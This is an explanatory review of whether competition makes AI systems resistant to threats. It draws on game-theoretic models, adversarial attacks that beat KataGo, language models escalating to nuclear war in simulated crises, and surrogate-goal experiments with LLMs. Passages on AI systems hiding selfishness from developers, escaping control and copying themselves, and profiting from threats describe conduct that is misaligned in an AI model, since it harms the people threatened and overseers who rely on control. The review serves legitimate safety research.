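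Chicken shows how little resistance may be enough. Suppose that a driver gets 5 by going straight while the other swerves, the one who swerves gets −1, and both get −100 if they crash. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of them 2 on average. If one driver insists on going straight, the other can swerve 97 per cent of the time. The aggressor then averages

0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85.

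This is less than the 2 she would have got from the coin, so a driver who knows the policy in advance has no reason to be aggressive.

The target needs to know the aggressor's payoffs quite accurately. If winning were worth 5.5 to her instead of 5, she would average about 2.34 by being aggressive and 2.25 by tossing the coin, so aggression would be worthwhile. Swerving only 90 per cent of the time would leave a much larger margin for error, but one in ten confrontations would end in a crash.

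The policy also does not stop an opponent who committed to going straight before learning about it. She too averages 1.85 and may wish she had waited, but she can no longer change course. The target averages −3.97 against her, whereas swerving would have given him −1. This table gives the target's average payoff if other opponents accept the coin toss whenever aggression would not raise their average payoff, and go straight against a target who always swerves.

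| Target's policy | Opponent who responds to the policy | Opponent who has already committed |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | −1 | −1 |
| Swerve 97% of the time | 2 | −3.97 |
| Never swerve | 2 | −100 |

Swerving 97 per cent of the time is better than always swerving if fewer than about half of opponents have already committed. Never swerving is better than always swerving only if fewer than 3 per cent have committed. Swerving 97 per cent of the time is therefore much better than never swerving here, but it is still the wrong policy when most opponents have already committed and cannot be influenced.

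It helps less in the threat game, because the threatener loses little by carrying out his threat. With e = 1, the owner has to refuse more than half the time to make threats unprofitable. She then loses about 6 on average to a threatener who has already committed, compared with 2 if she always conceded. This policy is better than always conceding if fewer than about a third of threateners ignore it. For always refusing, the limit is a fifth.

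If threats are cheaper to make and carry out, as they are for gangs that publish stolen data, the owner has to refuse more often. With t = 0.1 and k = 0, she could concede no more than 5 per cent of the time, which is close to always refusing.

### What "better at bargaining" means

DiGiovanni points out that one bargaining method can be more effective than another only against a particular mix of opponents, because other agents create the difficulties in bargaining. So we can't assume that all sufficiently capable agents will discover the best way to bargain, even though they might all discover the best way to build a bridge.

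Suppose one AI system develops where 10 per cent of opponents in games of Chicken have already committed, and another where 80 per cent have. Always swerving earns −1 in both settings. A firmer policy of swerving 97 per cent of the time earns 1.40 on average in the first setting, so competition favours it there, but it earns −2.78 in the second. Each system could be the best bargainer in its own setting and do worse than the other if they swapped settings.

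Which opponents a system meets may also depend on its own initial traits and those of its rivals. DiGiovanni therefore thinks that highly capable systems could learn different ways of bargaining from low-stakes encounters and bring them into high-stakes ones. If so, a system whose earlier opponents backed down when it refused would have little reason to assume that the next opponent will back down too.

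## Can a highly capable system remain vulnerable to threats?

An AI system could become very powerful without learning to handle threats if its skill at bargaining depends on which opponents it has met. How likely that is depends on where its power comes from.

On one view, power comes from general rationality. A system that can run a company or plan a military campaign has to weigh evidence, predict how others will react and use its resources well. Handling threats takes the same abilities, so it will be good at that too. On another view, power can come from skill in particular fields. A system might design better chips or persuade more voters than anyone else, yet reason about threats no better than an ordinary person. In the same way, a restaurant with an excellent cook can be full every night even if its owner gives a free meal to anyone who threatens her.

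On the second view, bargaining under threat is a separate skill that a system must be trained in, and rare threats provide little training. Supporters of the first view can reply that a system practises the parts of this skill in other work, such as when it predicts an opponent or plans ahead. But a system with these abilities may still give in. An owner who correctly predicts that a diner will post his review if refused has a good reason to give him the meal.

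### Money pumps and threats

Philosophers have worked out the first view most fully for a different weakness. Suppose someone has an apple, and she prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot. She will pay a penny for each swap, so after three swaps she has her apple back and is three pennies poorer. Such a series of trades is called a money pump. An agent avoids this one if its preferences aren't circular. If its preferences also satisfy a few other axioms, the agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely it thinks each is.

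Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines an argument, inspired by Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that sophisticated AI systems will act as if they maximize expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit them through money pumps. Bales thinks the argument has some force. Developers work hard to make systems more capable, the most capable systems survive, and AI systems will probably help to improve later ones. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should make systems less exploitable.

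Bales doubts that competitive selection would make agents completely immune to exploitation. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose a board has three members. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's preferences are then cyclic, even if no member's are. A democracy's preferences can also be cyclic as one government replaces another. Firms and states face strong competition, yet many still use these procedures. Bales infers that being exploitable does them little harm, or that the benefits of voting outweigh the harm.

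Giving in to threats may also do too little harm for competition to remove it, since most companies that paid ransoms seem to have stayed in business. However, ransomware gangs search for victims, whereas hardly anyone makes a living by exploiting boards through circular trades. Competition therefore probably acts more strongly against giving in to threats than against circular preferences.

Greater intelligence might even make an agent more exploitable. Bales cites the observation that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms while people violate them, possibly because an agent with a more detailed picture of the world has more preferences to keep consistent. A system that cares about more things can also be threatened in more ways. For example, an owner who cares only about tonight's takings has no reason to fear a bad review next week.

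### How much protection consistency gives

Immunity to money pumps is useful only if someone would otherwise use one against the agent. That person has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right things to trade. Even then, Bales points out, the exploiter could use another method. Employers can use economic power, fraudsters can use false information and states can threaten military action. None of these methods requires the victim to have inconsistent preferences.

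The restaurant owner would rather lose a meal than get a bad review, and would rather avoid both. These preferences are consistent. But if a diner is certain to post a bad review unless he gets a free meal, she maximises expected utility by giving him the meal, at least if refusing would not deter later threats. The victim of a money pump could keep what she has by declining to trade, whereas a target that refuses a threat may lose far more than the threatener demanded.

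Conceding is most like a money pump when r = 1, because it is then a certain loss that the owner could avoid by always refusing. But the axioms don't settle whether an agent should compare single acts or whole policies, so a system could satisfy every axiom and still concede every time. Bales treats the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory as largely independent of his question.

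He argues that it is uninformative to know only that a system maximises expected utility, because any behaviour fits that description for some choice of utilities. The fruit trader may want a banana first, then a carrot and then an apple. An owner may refuse a threat because she values her pride, or concede because she values a quiet life. One has to know what a system values to predict how it will respond to a threat.

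Some preferences could leave an agent very vulnerable to threats even if no money pump can exploit them. The continuity axiom rules out agents that would pay a fixed price to avoid any chance, however small, of a particular outcome. Bales finds that nobody has produced a money pump against agents that violate continuity. He imagines a system that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people and would pay as much to remove a 0.01 per cent risk of this as a 10 per cent risk.

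If someone threatened to cause such suffering, d would be infinite, so this system would concede unless a policy of refusing carried no risk. A very large finite harm would have almost the same effect.

Bales doubts that such preferences would make a system easy to exploit. If someone promised it infinite value in return for £100, the system would have to consider whether he was lying and whether another use of the money offered a better chance of infinite value. Similarly, the target of a threat can't be sure that the threatener will keep his word if it pays, and the payment uses up resources that might have prevented the same harm more reliably. These reasons not to pay are less convincing when the threatener has visibly prepared the harm and has kept his word before.

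### The costs of resistance

Developers who spend time making a system's preferences consistent could instead teach it finance, which might protect it better against shrewd traders. Perfect consistency also requires an impossible amount of computation if the system distinguishes very many possible states of the world.

A system may not even want a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A. The original system prefers C, so it would consider this paying for a worse outcome.

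Resisting threats has similar drawbacks. A system trained to refuse anything that resembles a threat might ignore a city's hygiene fine or reject a supplier's hard but fair terms. To do better, it has to distinguish threats from offers and estimate both e and r, which takes effort that its developers could put into something else.

Bales accepts the weaker claim that competition and training will push AI systems towards immunity to exploitation, especially in situations they are likely to meet and where the risk is serious. For instance, the systems might become immune to the kinds of exploitation that people can carry out, but other AI systems might still exploit them, particularly with access to their code.

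If the same holds for threats, a system may learn to refuse demands like those of ransomware gangs but get little practice with rare threats or threats that only another AI system could make. The optimistic argument depends on systems resisting new kinds of threat, and the weaker claim gives little reason to expect that they will.

### The Achilles heel hypothesis

Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that even a superintelligent system might make obviously bad decisions in certain situations. He defines an Achilles heel as a persistent flaw in a system's decision-making that design or training can introduce, and that causes failures in unusual situations but does little harm otherwise. He hypothesizes that highly successful agents can have such flaws. The hypothesis would be false if developers could rarely or never build a system at or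 above the human level that had one.

In one of his examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two boxes. A predictor who can read the agent's code puts a loss of $1 in the box she expects it to choose and a gain of $3 in the other. A causal agent treats the contents as already fixed. If it thinks each box is equally likely to contain the gain, it expects to win $1 per round, so it keeps playing. But the predictor is always right, so the agent loses $1 every time. This flaw would be hard to notice in ordinary work, where nobody predicts the agent's choices to defeat it.

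Conceding to threats is sometimes a flaw of this kind. Casper judges a way of making decisions by whether an agent trying to maximise its utility would commit to it in advance. With e = 1 and r = 0.9, such an agent would commit to refusing threats, so conceding is a flaw. With r = 0.5, the agent would do better to concede, so conceding is not a flaw. The agent would still be vulnerable to threats by the definition used here, because half of the threateners would have left a known refuser alone. General rationality therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to threats.

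Ordinary training could introduce the flaw. Many common forms of reinforcement learning score each choice only by the rewards that come after it. This would probably teach a system to give in to threats, as in the result by Bell and colleagues. Casper suggests that a system would learn to evaluate its policy as a whole if training also counted rewards from earlier in the episode.

Training that reinforces an agent's responses might not be enough to teach it to refuse in the threat game. If a threatener foresees a refusal and stays away, the agent has nothing to refuse, so the training has no refusal to reinforce. Keeping the version of the agent with the best total score avoids this problem, but only if threateners can tell the versions apart.

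Casper also gives reasons why such flaws might disappear. A system that understands decision theory may recognise its own weakness and correct for it, or build a successor without it. An evidential agent, for example, would rewrite its code if it knew it was about to face a problem in which evidential reasoning fails. If unusual training caused the flaw, the system may not repeat that training when it builds a successor. He concludes that most of these weaknesses would not survive by default once systems start designing other systems.

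### Which abilities come first

These remedies require a system that can examine its own reasoning and design a reliable successor. In the scenario Clifton describes, early systems can start destructive conflicts before they can do either. At that stage, they may be little better than people at proving how willing they are to fight, or at making promises that others believe. More advanced systems could make their promises believable with what he calls a "value handshake", in which they build a new system whose goal is to carry out their agreement.

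Suppose a system gains control of something important three years before it can redesign itself, and the chance of a high-stakes threat is 10 per cent each year. The chance of at least one such threat in those three years is about 27 per cent. Even if the system is certain to remove its weakness in the fourth year, the damage may already have happened.

Clifton says this order is possible but doesn't predict it. AI systems might learn to redesign software long before anyone lets them control a power grid. Developers can also change a system that can't yet change itself. He suggests writing instructions for the people who oversee AI systems on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage.

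Another of his suggestions would reduce the harm from threats without making the system refuse them. Developers could give it a "surrogate goal", so that it responds to threats of some harmless act, such as simulating clouds, the same way it responds to threats against what its overseer values. If a threatener chose the harmless threat and carried it out, the overseer would lose 0 instead of 10. But the system would still concede as often as before, and the overseer would still lose 2 each time it did. The method also works only if threateners are willing to make the harmless threat.

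### Superhuman Go programs with simple weaknesses

Experiments with the board game Go have tested whether great skill protects a system from opponents that look for its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned mainly by playing against itself. They trained an opponent against fixed copies of KataGo and let it use KataGo's neural network to predict replies. Training the opponent took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

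The opponent lost to most amateurs at Go, but it beat KataGo by luring KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones. Giving KataGo more time to search helped, but the opponent still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human experts could learn the trick and use it to beat several superhuman programs.

Self-play is a demanding form of competition, but it penalizes only weaknesses that some opponent exploits. KataGo's copies apparently rarely or never tried this attack, so KataGo didn't learn to defend against it. A system that trains mainly with copies that never threaten each other might likewise remain vulnerable to threats, however good it becomes at everything else.

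Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to add positions from known attacks to KataGo's training. The second was to train an attacker and a defender alternately for nine rounds. The third was to build a Go program with a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents.

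The table gives results for the first two defences. A "visit" is a unit of search, and the researchers estimate that play becomes superhuman at 64 visits per move.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known positions, December 2023 | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same program | Capturing a ring | 4,096 | 65% |
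| Trained on known positions, May 2024 | Capturing a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Trained for nine rounds | Capturing a ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same program | Capturing a ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |

The separately trained attacker in the fourth row needed less than 5 per cent of the computing power that went into the program it beat. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring trick. The differences between versions hardly matter to a person who knows the defence, but the programs did not generalise well from one to the next. The defences still gave partial protection. After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few per cent of its games against the attackers it had trained with, and it was harder for new attackers to beat when it searched further.

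Neither study measures vulnerability to threats. In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player never makes a demand that the opponent might sensibly meet. KataGo loses because it misjudges the board, whereas an owner who concedes may understand her situation perfectly. The results are still evidence that great skill doesn't make a system resistant to every kind of adversary. They also suggest that training against familiar threats might do little to protect against unfamiliar ones.

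Language models may generalise better, because a developer can explain a threat to them in words, just as an expert can warn a beginner about the ring trick. Manipulation is a related problem. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted it well in a broad range of tests, but the paper also calls robustness "far from solved".

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested behaviour that is closer to responding to threats. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

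Eight of these actions were concessions. Across roughly 650 choices, no model made one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. The models did sometimes reduce their level of violence. They did so 25 per cent of the time after their opponent took nuclear action of any kind, from an alert to an attack, and 18 per cent of the time after it used tactical nuclear weapons.

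These models look hard to coerce, but their refusals did not stop the threats. At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and both sides did in 95 per cent of games. According to the optimistic argument, threateners should give up when targets never concede. They may have continued partly because the two sides were also fighting over territory, so a model could gain by escalating even if its opponent never agreed to anything.

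Payne suggests two possible reasons the models never conceded. Their training may have left them able to escalate but not to surrender, or they may have believed that any concession would ruin their reputation. Some scenarios encouraged that belief with a warning that allies would defect if a leader backed down. In a game between two copies of Claude, one reasoned that backing down would show every rival in the world that pressure worked. The other rivals existed only in the story, though this would be a good reason to refuse if they were real and watching.

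GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether a game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. Opponents learned that it was unlikely to retaliate, and escalated. This resembles vulnerability to threats, although GPT-5.2 never formally conceded. With a deadline, it won six of its eight games.

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear attack on the 19th, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had just cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the story. Even so, a threatener who judges a system by its past restraint may be badly wrong, as may a developer who tests it in only one setting.

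The models also differed from one another. Payne recalls a 2025 tournament study he published with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which earlier models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, with catastrophic results against hostile opponents. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative players and retaliated against those who defected. The study measured how exploitable models were in a repeated game, which is closer to susceptibility to extortion than to vulnerability to a single threat. If resistance came mainly from general capability, leading models of the same period would probably behave more alike. The differences fit better with resistance being a separate trait that depends on training.

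The nuclear simulation measures willingness to back down in a war game, which is only part of vulnerability to threats. Many of the hostile actions came without a specific demand that the other side could meet. The experiment also did not compare how often models threatened opponents known to concede and opponents known to refuse. A model that never concedes may have chosen a good policy, or it may refuse whether or not refusing helps it.

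A more direct test would let threateners decide whom to threaten, and would vary e and r. A system that handled threats well would refuse when e = 0.1 and r = 0 but concede when e = 1 and r = 0.5, while one that had learned only to refuse or only to concede would respond the same way in both settings. Researchers could also show some threateners a record of the system's past responses and hide it from others. If threateners who saw the record made more threats, the system's concessions would be attracting threats.

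## What does the same competition do to those who make threats?

Selection acts on threateners as well as their targets. If threats lose money, fewer agents will make them. But if targets give in to the most determined threateners, determined threateners will become more common. So e and r, which are mostly fixed in the threat game, depend partly on how targets have responded in the past.

### Which threateners survive

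In a hypothetical town, committed diners threaten owners with a bad review and always post it if refused, bluffers make the same threat but never post, and quiet diners make no threats. A share x of owners concede. If owners can't tell committed diners from bluffers, a committed diner earns 3x − 1.5 per threat and a bluffer earns 2x − 0.5. The bluffer earns 1 − x more because he doesn't spend an evening on a review each time an owner refuses.

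Selection therefore lowers e as long as some owners refuse. Once diners carry out fewer than one in five refused threats, owners do better by refusing, even if r = 0. When fewer than a quarter of owners concede, bluffing loses money too, and quiet diners take over, as the optimists hope.

The result changes if owners can recognise a bluff. Suppose 90 per cent of owners concede to committed diners but refuse bluffers, and the other 10 per cent refuse everyone.

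| Diner | 90% concede and nobody can spot a bluff | 90% concede, but only to committed diners | All owners refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.5 |
| Bluffer | 1.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Quiet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Committed diners now do best, and would continue to as long as more than half of owners conceded to them. They lose little by committing, since they have to carry out only one threat in ten. Conceding only to credible threats is sensible for each owner, but it rewards diners for making their threats credible.

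If all owners refuse, committed diners lose the most and disappear fastest, but they do a lot of damage first. Suppose 90 per cent of diners are committed, the rest are quiet, and each owner meets one diner per period. If 100 owners all refuse, they receive bad reviews at a rate of 90 per period at first. Under replicator dynamics, with each unit of payoff adding one unit to the growth rate, they receive about 150 bad reviews before the threats die out, and each owner loses about 15 units of payoff in total. If every owner concedes, they receive no bad reviews, but each loses about 2 units per period for as long as the threats last. After about eight periods, the owners who refuse have lost less.

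This calculation assumes that losses make committed diners rarer. A diner who has bound himself can't learn from his losses, so the number of committed diners falls only if they run out of resources or others stop copying them. If neither happens, the reviews continue at 90 per period, and refusers lose an average of 9 each per period, while conceders lose 1.8. A population of refusers that meets such threateners therefore has more threats carried out against it than a population of conceders would.

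Selection can also favour threateners who recognise refusers. A committed diner who avoids all refusers earns 1.5x per owner he meets, which is 1.5(1 − x) more than one who threatens everyone. If half of the owners refuse, this skill is worth 0.75 per meeting, so diners who have it should spread and r should rise. If only one owner in ten refuses, it is worth 0.15. The pressure on threateners to recognise refusers is therefore weakest when refusers are rare, which is when refusers most need to be recognised.

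### Stubborn bargainers

Stubbornness can survive in ordinary bargaining too. Suppose pairs of agents have to divide 10 units and get nothing if they disagree. Stubborn agents always demand 7. Flexible agents accept the remaining 3 from a stubborn partner and split evenly with each other. While stubborn agents are rare, they earn nearly 7 per meeting and flexible agents earn about 5, so stubbornness spreads. But two stubborn agents get nothing when they meet, so stubbornness stops spreading once 40 per cent of agents are stubborn. Both types then average 4.2 per meeting, and 16 per cent of meetings end without a deal.

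An agent that insists on exactly half would average 3 in this population, because it would get nothing from the stubborn agents. But if more than about 29 per cent of agents had insisted on half from the start, demanding 7 would never have been profitable. Their resistance is a public good, like the refusals that deter diners.

The demands can also grow. When 60 per cent of agents are flexible, an agent that demands 9 would average 5.4 units per meeting, so it would displace those that demand 7. If flexible agents accept as little as one unit, 80 per cent of the population ends up demanding 9, and 64 per cent of meetings end without a deal. Selection therefore doesn't necessarily favour the stubborn agents that a designer would choose. Real bargainers often reject very low offers, which would limit how far demands grow.

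The agents in this model do not decide to be stubborn. Clifton describes a similar disposition, "unforgivingness", in which an agent would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept a settlement it dislikes. If two such agents prefer different settlements, they behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit.

### When harming a rival pays

Spite means taking a loss to harm others. It can benefit an agent if selection rewards relative performance. In a contest between two agents, one that gives up 1 point to make its rival lose 3 gains 2 points relative to that rival.

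In a larger group, the advantage shrinks because the harm falls on only one of many competitors. If an agent's standing is its own payoff minus the average payoff of the others, the same act changes its standing by 3/(n − 1) − 1 in a group of n agents.

| Agents in the contest | Giving up 1 to make a rival lose 3 | Carrying out a refused threat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | +9 |
| 4 | 0 | +2.3 |
| 11 | −0.7 | 0 |
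| 101 | −0.97 | −0.9 |

The bystanders in a large group also improve their standing, and they give up nothing. Spiteful agents therefore fall behind them.

Carrying out a threat remains worthwhile in larger groups than the simpler act of spite does, because it harms the target ten times as much as it harms the threatener. This applies only when the threatener and target are competitors. A restaurant owner might gain standing by ruining a rival restaurant, but a diner who ruined one would gain no standing among diners.

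Suppose a town has only two restaurants, and the owner of one, who cares only about beating his rival, threatens her. If she concedes, he finishes 3.5 ahead of her. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he finishes 8.5 ahead, so he would rather she refused. He could also take her payment and harm her anyway, which would put him another 9 ahead. Neither a reputation for refusing nor a willingness to pay protects her from him.

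Milder spite can still make a threat credible. If a threatener values each unit his target loses at more than 0.1 units of his own, he will carry out a refused threat even without any commitment or concern for his reputation. Above 0.15, he will threaten even a target he knows will refuse. However, the same spite gives him a reason to break his promise and harm the target after she pays, so she has less reason to concede.

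Spite can still help an agent survive in a large group if selection keeps only the top scorer. Suppose the leader has 10 points, the runner-up has 9, and everyone else has fewer than 8. The runner-up can win 8 to 7 by giving up 1 point to make the leader lose 3.

### Spite and vengefulness in AI training

Clifton cites evolutionary game theorists, including Hamilton (1970) and Possajennikov (2000), on how selection can favour spite. He warns that AI training could create similar pressures if developers select the agents that perform best relative to their opponents. He considers pure spite unlikely, but milder forms make conflict more attractive and leave fewer settlements that an agent would prefer to fighting.

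Hammond and colleagues think competitive training could also favour vengefulness, aggression and a taste for risk. This might happen if developers select agents on relative performance, or if agents have directly opposed goals, such as gaining control of the same limited resource. But they say it is still largely unknown whether rewarding relative performance makes agents more prone to conflict.

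A ranking doesn't reward spite unless the competitors can affect one another's scores. Two models that take the same programming test separately can't lower each other's scores, however much the developer cares about which scores higher. They may be able to in a trading contest or a war game, where they interact.

AI systems may also acquire such dispositions from human data, without any competition. Hammond and colleagues point out that people often mistake negotiations for zero-sum contests and judge fairness in their own favour. A model could learn both habits from human writing. Clifton also worries that a system might copy a tendency towards conflict that people would reject on reflection.

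Removing all willingness to punish would create a different problem, because punishment often sustains cooperation. Hammond and colleagues suggest that carefully measured punishments would sustain it better than vengefulness does. Clifton proposes finding and removing training environments that reward conflict-prone preferences, provided this doesn't make the agents less competitive. That condition may be hard to meet if rival developers keep those environments.

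### Wild selection and domestication

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued more broadly in 2023 that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich set out this argument and reply to it.

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only under special conditions, such as kinship or repeated exchanges of favours, which he doubts will hold between advanced AI systems and people. He expects competing companies and governments to hand more decisions to the most effective systems, and he thinks those systems will tend to deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints. If he is right,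 they would probably also make threats whenever doing so benefited them.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. People have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient, and have killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they want. So far, people have decided which AI systems to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich note that GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

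They also dispute that market competition must make technology more dangerous. Air travel became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because accidents damaged their reputations and partly because governments regulated them. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy.

This reply is convincing against the claim that competition alone makes AI systems selfish, but it is less reassuring about threats. Airline customers want safe planes because they would be on board in a crash, whereas the victims of a threatening AI system are usually not its customers. A firm that buys a negotiating agent might prefer one that frightens the firm's suppliers, and a ransomware gang certainly would. Both would be domesticating AI systems in the technical sense. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that domesticated systems aren't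 necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may select the most lethal weapons. Laws that make owners pay for the harm their agents do to others would therefore matter more than customers' preferences.

Domestication might also make some targets more vulnerable to threats. A developer who selects for obedience could end up with a system that obeys people who threaten it as readily as it obeys customers, unless the developer tests whether it treats them differently.

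One objection is that an AI system could understand how people select it and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that the system would already have to be selfish to do this, so the objection doesn't explain how selection made it selfish. But training could produce that first selfishness another way, and deception could then preserve it. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for resources. They compare this to domestic animals going feral. An escaped system that profited from threats could use the proceeds to run more copies of itself.

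### Making the threat harmless

A surrogate goal makes an AI agent respond to a harmless threat as it would to a real one. This would protect the target even if it still gave in to threats and threateners remained as common as before. In one scenario from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. With a surrogate goal, the owner's AI agent would react in the same way if the company threatened instead to burn the money it would have spent on the rumours.

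In the threat game, suppose an owner's agent concedes to half of all threats and e = 1. The owner loses 2 when the agent concedes and 10 when it refuses, so she loses 6 per threat on average. If the diner threatens to burn money instead, a refused threat no longer harms her, so she loses only 1 on average. The diner does as well as before if he burns as much as the review would have cost him.

The threatener therefore has no reason to object to the surrogate goal, but no reason to switch to targeting it either. To give him one, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to concede to ordinary threats. But if a threatener ignores the surrogate goal, the agent will refuse a dangerous threat more often than its owner intended. Another possibility is to choose a harmless threat that costs slightly less to carry out, such as burning 0.9 when posting a review would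 cost 1.

The threatener also has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money, even though the agent's owner doesn't. An agent that remembers the threat is harmless may refuse it, and the diner would then go back to threatening to leave the bad review.

### Tests with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond in this way. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They compared how often GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all old models now, gave in to each.

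The simplest of the four methods was to explain surrogate goals in the model's instructions. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, so that GPT-3.5 answered both kinds of threat alike. The third divided the task into three separate conversations. In the first, the model decided whether the threat was to burn money. If it was, the model rewrote it as an ordinary threat in the second conversation and answered the rewritten threat in the third, where nothing revealed that the original had been harmless. The fourth method added fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

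Fine-tuning matched the responses to the two kinds of threat most closely. The three-step method did almost as well, and simple instructions did much worse. But GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so its three-step results were usable in only 55 scenarios.

They also checked 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. A model with a badly implemented surrogate goal might make extreme efforts to save the money. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for fine-tuning. Simple instructions changed them by more than 10 per cent when the model answered without reasoning first. The researchers therefore preferred the three-step method overall.

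In the researchers' preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to serious ones. For example, someone might threaten to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless they get a concession. The researchers had to rewrite the instructions to get more varied and sensible behaviour before they could test surrogate goals. This suggests that these models' responses to threats depended heavily on the wording of their instructions.

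The study tested only how targets reply, so it doesn't show that threateners would believe in a surrogate goal or choose the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

### Would competition favour surrogate goals?

If threateners switch to harmless threats, surrogate goals should help their owners compete. With e = 1, an owner whose agent concedes nine times in ten loses 2.8 per threat on average without a surrogate goal and 1.8 with one. But a surrogate goal protects her only when the agent refuses a threat. If the agent always concedes, she loses 2 either way, so selection doesn't favour the surrogate goal.

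The advantage could also disappear if harmless threats are easier to make. A diner who threatens to burn his own money may have less to fear from the police than one who threatens to ruin a business. If the number of threats rose by more than about 55 per cent, the owner in this example would be worse off than before.

Where threateners usually recognise refusers, a policy of refusing may do even better. With r = 0.9 and e = 1, a refuser loses only 1 per threatener she meets. She could add a surrogate goal and lose nothing, provided the remaining threateners chose the harmless threat. Spiteful threateners, who want the harm to be real, would not choose it, and neither would a kidnapper who wants publicity for a killing.

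*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes surrogate goals as an example of a "safe Pareto improvement", a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) expects advanced AI systems to use such methods by default, but is not confident enough to rely on this.

One obstacle is that protection may make an agent bargain harder. An owner who knows that refused threats can no longer hurt her may tell her agent to refuse every demand. A diner who expects this has no reason to use the harmless threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. The agent deciding what to concede would then already care about the harmless threat and have a reason not to provoke it.

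Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a developer who forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could avoid this by letting the system adopt one without approval when it cannot consult people.
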